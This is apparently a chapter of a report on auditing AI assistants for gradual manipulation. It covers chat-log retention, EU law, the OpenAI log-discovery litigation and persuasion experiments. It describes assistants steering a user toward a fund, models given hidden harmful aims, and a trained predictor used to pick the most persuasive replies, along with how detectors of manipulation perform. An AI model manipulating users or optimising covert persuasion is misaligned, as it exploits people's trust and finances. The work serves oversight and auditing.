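Suppose Ruth deletes nothing herself, current policies stay in place, and an auditor arrives some time after 31 December. The table shows how many of the thirty conversations the provider would still hold in a form linked to her.

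| How she used the assistant | After 30 days | After 18 months | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Grok, saved chats | Thirty | Thirty | Thirty |
| Claude, saved chats | Thirty | Probably thirty | Probably thirty |
| Gemini or the older Copilot app, default settings | Thirty | None | None |
| Gemini, set to delete after three months | About five | None | None |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | None | None | None |
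| Her bank's chatbot, standard API logs | None | None | None |
| Her bank's chatbot, zero data retention | None | None | None |

The 18-month rule deletes the oldest conversations first, and an auditor needs those as a baseline. Ruth's January conversation, with its full paragraph on losses, is deleted in July of the next year, so the complete year of her conversations exists for only about seven months. By the end of that October, everything up to April is gone, including the conversation in which the managed fund first appeared as one of four examples. To an auditor who starts then, the assistant seems to have been mentioning the fund all along.

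With a three-month retention window, conversations from January are deleted before October, so an auditor could detect the drift only if someone had saved scores from the earlier conversations.

Chat data that providers keep longer usually isn't linked into a full user history. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Anthropic de-identifies the copies it uses for training. An auditor could use either collection to study individual answers, much as with conversation sampling, but probably couldn't reconstruct Ruth's year of chats.

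For some users, no provider has a full history. Google doesn't link signed-out use of Gemini to an account, and xAI may keep signed-out users' content anonymously where the law allows. If someone turns off Gemini's "Keep activity" setting, Google keeps their chats for only 72 hours. People who switch between assistants split their history across providers. Users can also delete the conversation that matters most to an audit, perhaps because they found it embarrassing.

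### European law against keeping too much

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to justify how long they keep chat logs by the principles in Article 5, but it sets no fixed time limit. If Ruth lives in the UK, as her saving in pounds suggests, the UK's version gives her much the same protection.

Purpose limitation means that a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Ruth supplied her savings figures to get advice, and auditing that advice is a different purpose, though not a far-fetched one. Google's notice for European users already lists protecting users, and research that "benefits the public", among the interests it relies on. A provider could name auditing for manipulation as a purpose and tell users so.

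The next two principles are harder to satisfy. Data minimisation limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose, and storage limitation lets it keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. If the full histories of 100,000 randomly chosen users would reveal a drift toward one fund, a provider would struggle to justify keeping the histories of more than a billion. The case for keeping everyone's history is stronger when the harm is rare or when an auditor has to investigate one person's complaint, but someone would still have to make that case. The GDPR does allow longer storage for scientific research and statistics, with safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

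Article 17, the right to erasure, lets people have their data deleted in situations such as when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. It has exceptions for legal claims, for duties under EU or national law, and for research that deletion would seriously impair. A provider could use the research exception to keep some of what Ruth deletes, but it would be hard to justify keeping every user's deleted chats that way.

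A legislature could avoid much of this by ordering providers to keep everything, since legal duties are an exception, but in the EU such an order would face Court of Justice rulings against blanket retention. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the Court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The Court accepted the aim of fighting serious crime, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no conceivable link to a crime, and put no adequate limits on access to the data. In Tele2 Sverige (2016), the Court applied similar reasoning to national laws. It held that member states could not order general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, though they could order targeted retention for serious crime under strict conditions.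 Later rulings have made some room for general retention, mainly for serious and present threats to national security.

Both rulings concerned telecoms metadata (the facts about a message rather than its text) that companies had to keep for the state's use, so neither directly covers chat logs. A provider that keeps conversations by choice is subject to the GDPR, and these cases don't make ChatGPT's default history illegal.

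The EU Court of Justice's rulings on telecoms data retention would matter a great deal to a law that ordered providers to archive every conversation. Such an archive would be harder to defend than the telecoms records because it would hold the content of users' conversations. The Court found in 2014 that the Data Retention Directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it didn't let anyone learn the content of communications. The archive might be easier to defend in another respect, since its purpose would be to watch the company rather than its users, and the law could bar the police from using it. The Court would still want to know why everyone's data was necessary. A law that required providers to keep a random sample of accounts for a fixed period, with a judge or independent body controlling access, would have a much better chance of being upheld.

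### European law that requires logs

By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

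These duties haven't started yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both dates.

A general assistant mostly falls outside these logging duties anyway. The Act classes a system as high-risk by its intended purpose, and the list includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. It also includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, which is the closest the logging duties come to covering persuasion. An assistant that people ask about politics isn't intended for that. A company that repurposes a general model for a listed use can become the provider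 of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. Investment advice isn't on the list, so Ruth's bank would need to keep logs under the AI Act if its chatbot assessed her for a loan, but not if it sold her a fund.

Even where the duties apply, six months of logs is a short record for detecting gradual manipulation. In December, the logs would go back only to about July, when the fund had already been in the answers for three months. Article 12 also refers to "events" and doesn't require logs to contain every prompt and answer in full, so a company might comply by recording only times, versions and error codes.

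Financial regulation may help an auditor more than AI law does. EU rules require investment firms to keep communications intended to lead to certain client transactions for five years, and the UK has similar rules. Whether they cover a particular chatbot depends on what it does, but a regulator investigating a bank would be sensible to ask about these rules first.

### The privacy case against a total archive

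AI providers have argued forcefully against keeping all user data. In 2025, a court order in a copyright lawsuit made OpenAI preserve even deleted chats. Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, wrote that the demand "abandons long-standing privacy norms and weakens privacy protections". OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) argues that indefinite retention breaks the company's promises to its users and puts their privacy at risk. OpenAI was a defendant with its own reasons to resist the order, but its argument may still be right.

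The order shows that if a provider builds an archive for auditors, anyone with a good enough legal claim can ask for it. Governments can too, and Google lists enforceable government requests among its reasons for processing Gemini data. A user who confides in an assistant about an illness or an affair therefore has to trust the provider and every court and government that might have power over it, for as long as the archive lasts.

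Breaches are harder to undo. Some of the code that Grok Build uploaded may have contained passwords and access keys, and Axios pointed out that developers might have to replace them even after SpaceXAI deleted its copies. If Ruth's chats leaked, she couldn't replace what she wrote about her savings or her family.

Retention could also lead users to censor themselves. The Court of Justice worried in 2014 that blanket retention would make people feel that their private lives were under constant surveillance. Google already warns Gemini users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. If Ruth took that warning seriously, she might leave out her savings and get worse advice, and an auditor would then be studying conversations she had held knowing that others might read them.

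Large businesses evidently find these arguments persuasive. Anthropic says many of its customers, especially in regulated industries, found even 30 days' retention difficult, and that it worked with more than 100 of them on an alternative. Members of the public had no comparable negotiation over their chats. Stanford (2025) reported that its researchers found long retention periods in AI developers' privacy policies, and a general lack of transparency and accountability.

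The reply is that the archive largely exists already. OpenAI's servers hold the full history of everyone who uses ChatGPT with the default settings and never deletes anything, and that history is open to the same breaches and court orders whether or not anyone audits it. If the danger comes from storing the conversations, barring auditors from them removes very little of it and mainly ensures that only the company learns anything from them.

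I find this reply convincing for chats that users have chosen to keep.

The case for keeping conversations is much weaker for the ones users deleted. Ruth decides how long her ChatGPT history lasts, and an archive of every conversation would take that choice away. It would also store the conversations people most wanted gone, even though auditors could probably learn most of what they need from a sample of the rest.

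## The court record: what happened when OpenAI had to keep and hand over its logs

For four and a half months in 2025, OpenAI was under a court order to keep chats that its users had deleted. The New York Times had sued it for copyright infringement in December 2023, other publishers had followed, and they wanted to see what ChatGPT had been telling people. The fight over those logs is the best public evidence of what happens when a large provider has to keep and search users' conversations. Most of that evidence comes from the two sides' filings, in which OpenAI had reason to overstate the difficulty of the work and the publishers had reason to understate it.

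### Keeping what users had deleted

In February 2024, OpenAI told the Times's lawyers that keeping all ChatGPT inputs and outputs indefinitely would be disproportionate and "not feasible". The publishers asked for a court order anyway. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused in January 2025, but she asked OpenAI to explain "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". She still had no clear answer by 13 May, when her *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

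Two days later OpenAI told the court it was taking what steps it could. In an objection filed on 3 June, OpenAI (2025) said it was now preserving the text of prompts and answers for consumer ChatGPT and the API. It said that complying with the order as written would take months of engineering, at a cost that is redacted in the public version. Wang limited the duty to what OpenAI was already preserving.

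So a provider can stop deleting text within three weeks if it has to. Storage was affordable. Even if users had deleted every word they wrote, keeping the text from those months would have cost about $14,000 a month per copy at Amazon's bulk price. OpenAI's stronger reason for refusing was its promise to users that it would honor their deletions.

But the order left large gaps. OpenAI told customers that it didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API traffic under zero data retention, so it might not have covered Ruth's conversations with her bank's chatbot. The report of 3 June mentions only text, not pictures or voice. Whether OpenAI kept all the text is in dispute, and Wang said in February 2026 that there was still "an ongoing issue about how and whether" it had complied. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025.

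### Twelve weeks for twenty million logs

OpenAI said that it held tens of billions of consumer conversations and that sampling was the only way to analyse them. The publishers asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million. According to the law firm newsletter *Special Edition* (Anderson Kill, 2025), the 20 million covered December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI estimated that it would need 12 weeks to prepare 20 million logs and 36 weeks to prepare 120 million.

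The work takes so long because of where old logs are. According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in their joint filings, OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for about 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. To hand over an old log, OpenAI has to:

1. retrieve it from offline storage;
2. decompress it and convert it into a form that analysts can use;
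3. run de-identification software over it;
4. save the result where the other side's experts can read it.

Vincent Monaco, who gave five sworn statements about OpenAI's data systems, said in August 2025 that he knew of no earlier effort to pull individual records out of the main offline store. He expected de-identifying 20 million logs to take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. That amounts to three or four days of human work, with the rest of the time needed for the software to run.

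| Sample | OpenAI's estimate | Logs per week | Logs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 12 weeks | 1.7 million | 2.8 |
| 120 million | 36 weeks | 3.3 million | 5.5 |
| The extra 100 million alone | 24 weeks | 4.2 million | 6.9 |

The estimates imply that six times as many logs would take only three times as long. If there is a fixed set-up time and each log then takes the same amount of time, set-up would take about seven weeks and every 4.2 million logs would take another week. At that rate, ten billion conversations would take 46 years.

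That figure reflects the pipeline more than the limit of what is possible. Monaco estimates that de-identification alone runs at 5 to 7 million logs a week, so it probably accounts for most of the time each extra log takes. The provider's own audit team might be able to skip that step, and more machines would presumably speed up the others. Still, a model can read a year of everyone's chats for tens of millions of dollars only if the text is stored where the model can access it, and OpenAI's older logs were not stored that way.

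### What the publishers received

The publishers accepted the 20 million logs as a first step. OpenAI de-identified the whole sample but then declined to hand it over, and proposed to search it and pass on only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered full production on 7 November 2025. In its objection of 24 November, OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant to their claims. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the company's concern for privacy a pretext. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang denies OpenAI’s reconsideration of ruling* (2025) reported in early December that Wang had let her order stand.

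District judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026), he found that Wang had sufficiently weighed users' privacy and was entitled to reject the idea of OpenAI searching the logs itself. An auditor of persuasion would also want more than the provider's search results, because the "irrelevant" conversations are the baseline. If a provider searched Ruth's history for conversations about the managed fund, the results would omit the January conversation, which never mentioned the fund.

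Stein also reasoned that users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI and that the company kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning fits saved chats much better than deleted ones. His ruling helps people who are suing OpenAI, but not academics who just want to see the logs.

When Stein ruled, the publishers already had a first version of the sample, which OpenAI had produced on 15 December. An AI tool with extra layers added by OpenAI had made more than 19 billion redactions in it. Wang calculated at a hearing that this was over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". If the average log was as long as one of Ruth's conversations (ten exchanges and about 3,750 words), the tool made one redaction for every three words.

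OpenAI produced a second version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, 24 weeks after Monaco's August estimate and a week before the parties' deadline for gathering evidence. Legal argument caused much of the delay, so it is a poor measure of how long the engineering took. The publishers say that even this version hides some of their own names and web domains, which they most needed to search for.

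In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported. She told the parties to agree on how to de-identify them. These logs predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

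OpenAI staff had assembled the 88 million logs separately from the 20 million sample, for Project Giraffe, an internal study of how often ChatGPT repeated copyrighted text. The publishers say the larger collection existed by June 2023. OpenAI called the collections unrepresentative and incomplete. An auditor could learn very little from them about what a 2026 model does to its users.

In May 2026, OpenAI said that the 78 million logs it had fought to withhold had been available to the publishers since April 2025, on the computer it had set up for inspecting training data. The publishers think that OpenAI either buried the collection or didn't know it was there. OpenAI had also told them in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. An auditor with access to all the logs but no guide to them could easily be in the same position as the publishers.

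### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to accept as established that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying. They also want the jury to hear that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, and they want OpenAI to pay their costs.

OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In its formal opposition, filed on 14 August, the company argued that it had neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). OpenAI considers its conduct routine for a heavily fought case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).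 Microsoft, its co-defendant, also opposed the sanctions motion. The court seems not to have ruled on it by early October 2026.

| Dispute | What the publishers allege | OpenAI's reply | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the logs | OpenAI went on deleting after the order, and lost about 5% of the logs chosen for the sample | It did not violate the order | Nothing final on compliance |
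| Searching the logs | OpenAI already had search tools and millions of searchable, de-identified logs while saying it couldn't search | It did not misrepresent its abilities | Wang found that Monaco was not properly prepared for questioning in January 2026, and that a pattern of objections, and the answers he gave as a result, frustrated the questioning; no ruling on whether OpenAI misled the court |
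| The 20 million sample | Deletions and substitutions skewed it | The court should not bar its use | Wang called the first, over-redacted version unusable; no ruling on the substitutions |

The publishers accuse OpenAI of both deleting and compressing logs, a difference that matters to an auditor because compressed chats still exist. They say OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs, along with billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had held in temporary mode. That is more or less what its published policies say it does, and the legal question is whether the lawsuit required it to stop. The publishers also say that on at least 24 occasions OpenAI compressed tens of billions of other chats, making them "unsearchable". Monaco planned to decompress some of these for the 20 million sample.

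The publishers say OpenAI deleted the sample's missing logs while the preservation order applied. The deletion dates will matter, because OpenAI handed over the sample eleven weeks after its duty to keep newly deleted chats ended. OpenAI replaced the missing logs with others, and replaced a further 731,402 because of a processing error. This second group is 3.7% of the sample, not another 5% as stated in the motion. The publishers argue that the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked something up on the web. In an audit of Ruth's year, those would be the conversations in which the assistant read the fund's page.

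The publishers and OpenAI may both be describing real systems when they disagree about whether OpenAI could search its logs. The publishers point to tools built for Project Giraffe, a search of API logs for the examples in the Times's complaint, and a search of the 30-day tables. None of these shows that OpenAI could search tens of billions of compressed logs. But in May 2025 Monaco stated that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching even "a large dataset" of decompressed logs for specific content, and would have to design one. If the Giraffe tools did this, his statement was wrong. Crane-Newman notes in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* that the testimony that might settle the question is blacked out of the public motion.

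The 30-day tables are the most useful detail here for anyone planning an audit. The publishers say they had asked OpenAI to search each month's logs before deleting or compressing them. It is right to search then, whatever the court decides about who misled whom. If a provider scored every conversation for persuasion while it was still in those tables, it could follow the scores over time without retrieving the conversations from offline storage.

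### Whether deleted chats differ from kept ones

OpenAI argued partly that it didn't need to keep deleted chats because it already had tens of billions of retained conversations to sample, and a few more would add nothing. This holds only if the deleted chats resemble the rest. Wang had raised this problem in January 2025 with a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes all their chats.

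OpenAI replied that nobody had produced evidence of such people. Its argument was stronger for the API, where logs normally expire on a fixed schedule and customers can't choose to delete only the incriminating ones. For consumer chats, neither side knew. Wang refused to lift the preservation duty in her *Order* (2025) of 16 May and asked for a way to find out whether the two groups differed "in any material way".

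In a filing of 23 May, OpenAI (2025) offered two random, anonymised samples, one from the chats it ordinarily keeps and one from those chats combined with the ones it ordinarily deletes. The publishers rejected the offer, but Wang endorsed the idea four days later and told OpenAI to draw up a procedure.

Mixing deleted and kept chats in one sample is a weak design because it dilutes the difference the comparison is meant to detect. The publishers had estimated that 0.006% of conversations might be relevant to their claims. Suppose that is the rate among kept chats, that the rate among deleted chats is twice as high, and that users delete one chat in ten. A sample of 10 million kept chats would then contain about 600 relevant conversations, and a mixed sample of the same size about 660. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. A sample of 10 million deleted chats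 only would contain about 1,200, a difference too large to plausibly attribute to chance.

OpenAI carried out a comparison under the court's order, using its 30-day tables. The publishers' motion gives the result and the share of conversations that OpenAI deleted, but both are blacked out in the public version. In January 2026, the publishers still wanted the deleted chats and asked for OpenAI to retrieve what could be millions of them, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026).

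Even if the result became public, it would not apply to persuasion. Someone who deletes a chat containing a pirated article is hiding what they did, but Ruth might delete a conversation because she was embarrassed about money or because she had come to distrust the advice. Only the second reason is connected to what the assistant did to her. An auditor would have to repeat the comparison before the deleted chats expired, using a classifier for manipulation instead of a search for news articles.

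### What a persuasion audit would have got from these logs

The publishers' experts could look for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles, and such a match can appear in a single answer. An auditor looking for persuasion has no original text to compare answers with, and in Ruth's case no single answer contains the persuasion.

It is unclear from the public record whether the 20 million logs kept each user's conversations linked, which an auditor of persuasion would need to know first. *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, says that filings describe OpenAI hashing conversation identifiers, or replacing them with scrambled codes. Consistent codes for accounts would have kept the links, but the summary mentions only conversation identifiers, which don't identify the user.

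Links would have helped very little anyway, because the parties were sampling individual conversations. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, a sample of 20 million would include one in a thousand. The sample would have a 3% chance of including any of Ruth's thirty conversations, and about a one in 2,300 chance of including two. If OpenAI had sampled accounts instead, the same 20 million logs could have covered a full year of conversations for about 670,000 people like her.

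Sampling by account might be harder if the offline store organizes logs by date, which seems possible given its monthly cycle. But ChatGPT can show Ruth her January conversation within seconds, so some live system must organize saved chats by account. An auditor would do better to start there, although any chats she deleted will be missing.

The auditor and the provider also need to agree in advance on how to de-identify the logs. In the first version of the sample, de-identification removed so much that the logs were useless, and the publishers say the second version was still missing some of the words they were searching for. In Ruth's history, the equivalent would be the name of the fund, the fee, the £45,000 and the colleague. If a tool blanked all of these, an auditor would see thirty conversations about investing but couldn't tell what the investment was. If it replaced each name with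 a consistent label, such as "Fund A", an auditor could still see that Fund A was one of four examples in April and the only one left in October, and that the colleague from June came up again in July. The auditor and the provider could test the tool on a few hundred conversations before running it on millions. The test would take an afternoon, and one like it might have saved the publishers five weeks.

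OpenAI also made a proposal in May 2025 that would suit an auditor investigating a complaint. If the publishers could identify particular users with relevant conversations, OpenAI would preserve everything from those accounts from then on. This would keep a linked history for those users without affecting anyone else's deletions. The publishers did not name any users. A regulator acting for Ruth could name her, but only after she had complained, and by then she would probably have bought the fund.

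## Experiments: how large, fast and lasting the influence of AI is

To learn whether a model has changed people's minds, researchers have to ask them what they believe before and after they talk to it, then compare them with similar people who had no such conversation. The publishers could not have learned this about ChatGPT even by reading all 20 million logs. More than 80,000 people have now taken part in experiments that make this comparison. The results are relevant to proving influence, not to keeping or re-reading logs, and they give an auditor a rough idea of how large an effect to look for.

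### A single conversation

In the standard design, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 at the start and end of the experiment. In between, a randomly chosen group has a persuasive conversation with a model for about ten minutes, while the rest have a neutral chat or no conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If people like Ruth would otherwise average 40 on "I should invest my savings", an effect of 10 points means they average 50 after the conversation.

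*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and would move those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points.

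Two versions of GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart, differed by about 3 points in persuasiveness. A provider could therefore make its assistant noticeably more persuasive with a routine update, perhaps without meaning to. An auditor could trace the change only if the logs recorded the model version.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments around real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which a model argued for one of the two leading candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), they report larger effects on candidate preference than researchers typically find for video adverts. As Nature Asia points out, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

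*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. The 6,923 participants didn't learn whether they were talking to a person or a model, and a control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. On ten UK policy questions, the models moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of them world champions. After about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7 points.

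The same researchers tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. These sums are far smaller than Ruth's £45,000. On larger decisions, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative trial of 6,474 people, in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation.

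Most of these models were told to persuade, which Ruth's assistant presumably wasn't. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, is closer to her case. Every version of the model shifted opinions relative to the control group, even without explicit instructions to persuade, though the size and direction of the shift depended on the stance the model took.

Experiments have so far found that personal information makes AI only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added 0.4 points on average. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the models in the 2025 experiments had little more than a person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and some demographic and political details.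 These experiments didn't test an assistant with a year of conversations about Ruth's job, savings and colleague, which would contain much more information about her.

### What remains months later

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. The table shows how much remained when researchers asked the same people again. The figure for the election experiments comes from a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website.

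| Persuader and subject | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | One month | 36–42% of the effect |
| AI on election candidates (Lin and colleagues, 2025) | More than a month | About a third |
| AI on UK policy (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Humans on UK policy (same experiments) | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 of 7.3 points, too little to tell from zero |
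| Claude Opus 4.6 on donations (same paper) | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect on a new donation |
| Canvassers on donations (same paper) | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect on a new donation |

The experiments used different models and questions, so the rows don't form a single curve. Still, an auditor who checks in December for the effect of one January conversation should probably expect about 2 points, not 10 or 15. The margin of error on the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3. The researchers hadn't originally planned the follow-up, and about two-thirds of the original participants answered it, but return rates were similar whether people had talked to a model or a human.

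An average shift of 1.9 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in fifty crossed nearly the whole scale while the others went back to their old opinions. Auditors might detect the first by sampling users, but to detect the second they would need to find the few people who changed a lot.

A belief's fading also helps little if the person has already acted on it. If Ruth's enthusiasm for the managed fund had worn off by spring, she would still have her money in it and be paying the fees.

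### What repeated conversations add

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues left open whether repeated conversations would sustain these effects or compound them. If each of Ruth's thirty conversations had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, she would end up 57 points from where she started. If each conversation only restored the effect of the previous one, she would end up about 2 points away. Both calculations borrow a figure from models arguing about politics, but the gap between them shows that an experiment with a single conversation can settle little about the effect of a year of conversations.

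*Talk2AI* comes closest to testing the effect of repeated conversations. Once a week for four weeks, its 770 Italian participants each had a ten-turn conversation about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. They were randomly assigned to talk to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large. After each session, participants rated how convinced they still were of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

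The paper describes the dataset without reporting whether opinions moved further each week. The data are public, so other researchers can check, but the design limits what they can conclude. Every participant talked to a model, so there is no control group. The researchers also told the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments rather than win them over to a position. Self-reported change can also be hard to interpret. In one sample record, a participant was still 100% convinced of their original arguments but rated the conversation 50 out of 100 for changing their opinion.

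Other studies of repeated contact measured different outcomes. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use with 981 people, but its main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people and unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, rather than persuasion. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* found that people's general attitudes toward AI chatbots stayed largely stable, but each condition lasted only five days.

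Within one long conversation, influence seems to level off. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) followed participants and models turn by turn and found that both changed their positions less often as the conversation went on, and mostly kept them from turn 21 onward. This may not hold for a year of separate conversations. Ruth had days or weeks between hers, when she could forget her objections or hear about another colleague's profits.

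Much longer trials exist for chatbots that help people with their health. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a review, includes a 48-week trial that measured whether people had stopped smoking. The odds of quitting were almost the same with the chatbot as without it (a ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference). But the margin of error ran from 0.18 to 1.84, so the chatbot could have cut the odds by four-fifths or nearly doubled them. A before-and-after study in the same review found slightly larger gains in physical activity after 12 weeks than after 6. This is consistent with an effect that builds up over time, but people's habits can change over 12 weeks for other reasons.

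The experiments on belief therefore cover conversations spread over minutes to weeks, while people worry about gradual manipulation over months or years. Even a four-week study can lose most of its participants. Of the 2,644 people who registered for *Talk2AI*, only 814 completed all four sessions. A year-long trial would probably lose more, and the people who stayed might be those who most liked the assistant.

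A long trial of harmful manipulation would also be hard to justify. Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes harms and revealed the assistant's hidden aim at the end of the session. In a year-long version, participants might act on bad financial advice long before they learned of that aim. A provider could avoid this by testing an improvement, such as the version that always states fees and risks, because nobody in that trial would get worse advice than usual.

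### Predicting belief change from a transcript

An auditor might learn about influence from stored logs alone if a model could read a conversation and estimate how far the user's opinion had moved. Shen and colleagues tested this idea using 1,035 conversations between GPT-4o and people in the US and UK. In four of the six versions, the assistant had a hidden aim, which was harmful in two and beneficial in two. Participants rated a relevant belief before and after five to ten exchanges. In conversations about starting to invest, they rated the belief that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

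The researchers first applied four existing methods for judging manipulation and persuasion, which gave nine scores for each conversation. Eight had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs had moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An auditor who used the other eight to decide which accounts to examine for changes in belief would be choosing almost at random. The auditor might still find objectionable wording, which is what most of these methods are meant to detect.

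Asking a model to predict the change directly worked better. Four models achieved correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 when given the transcript, the belief statement and the person's starting rating. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference.

Despite these correlations, the best model predicted belief changes only slightly better than a guess that ignored the transcripts. Guessing the average change every time would give a typical error of about 22 points, which is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of belief changes in the experiment. The best model's error, measured in the same way, was 20 points. The models also had participants' starting ratings from 0 to 100, whereas an auditor would have no such rating for Ruth, who didn't give her assistant one in January.

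Averaging over thousands of users would cancel random errors, but not a consistent bias. GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low on average, and Llama 3.1's were 2.8 points too high. These biases are about as large as the effect that remained after several months in the 2026 follow-up. An auditor could still compare users of two model versions, as long as the predictor was equally biased for both groups.

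A model trained for the task may do better. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with known changes in opinion to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a reply would be. They then had open models, which anyone can download and modify, write at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted score. The predictions were accurate enough that this increased persuasion by 2.3 points.

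A predictor like this could help an auditor find persuasive replies or help a company write them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the 2026 experiments, doesn't let researchers share transcripts with outsiders, partly to protect personal data and partly because someone might use the transcripts to train persuasive models. An auditor who wanted similar training data would have to collect it independently by asking users for their opinions before and after conversations.

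### Warning people during the conversation

Some researchers have run the detector while the user can still act on its findings. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw an interface that named the tactics in the model's replies, highlighted the relevant wording and explained what the model might be trying to achieve. The beliefs of people who saw these warnings moved 78% less toward the hidden aim than the beliefs of those who saw none.

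The result suggests that much of the effect came from hiding the aim, which fits the definition of manipulation as covert influence. But people who saw the warnings also rated the assistant as less reliable and its advice as less actionable, so they may have discounted everything it wrote. They were all dealing with a manipulative assistant, so the experiment can't show how many people would reject good advice after a false alarm. A warning can also weaken persuasion without pointing to a tactic. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people had heard that it was politically biased.

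Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings on 150 people who were planning a trip and researching a work presentation. The researchers had scripted manipulative behaviour, such as flattery or favouring a brand, into the conversations. Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Short warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. Three other designs, in which people were briefed beforehand or had to write a response, had no statistically significant effect, although each group had only about thirty people.

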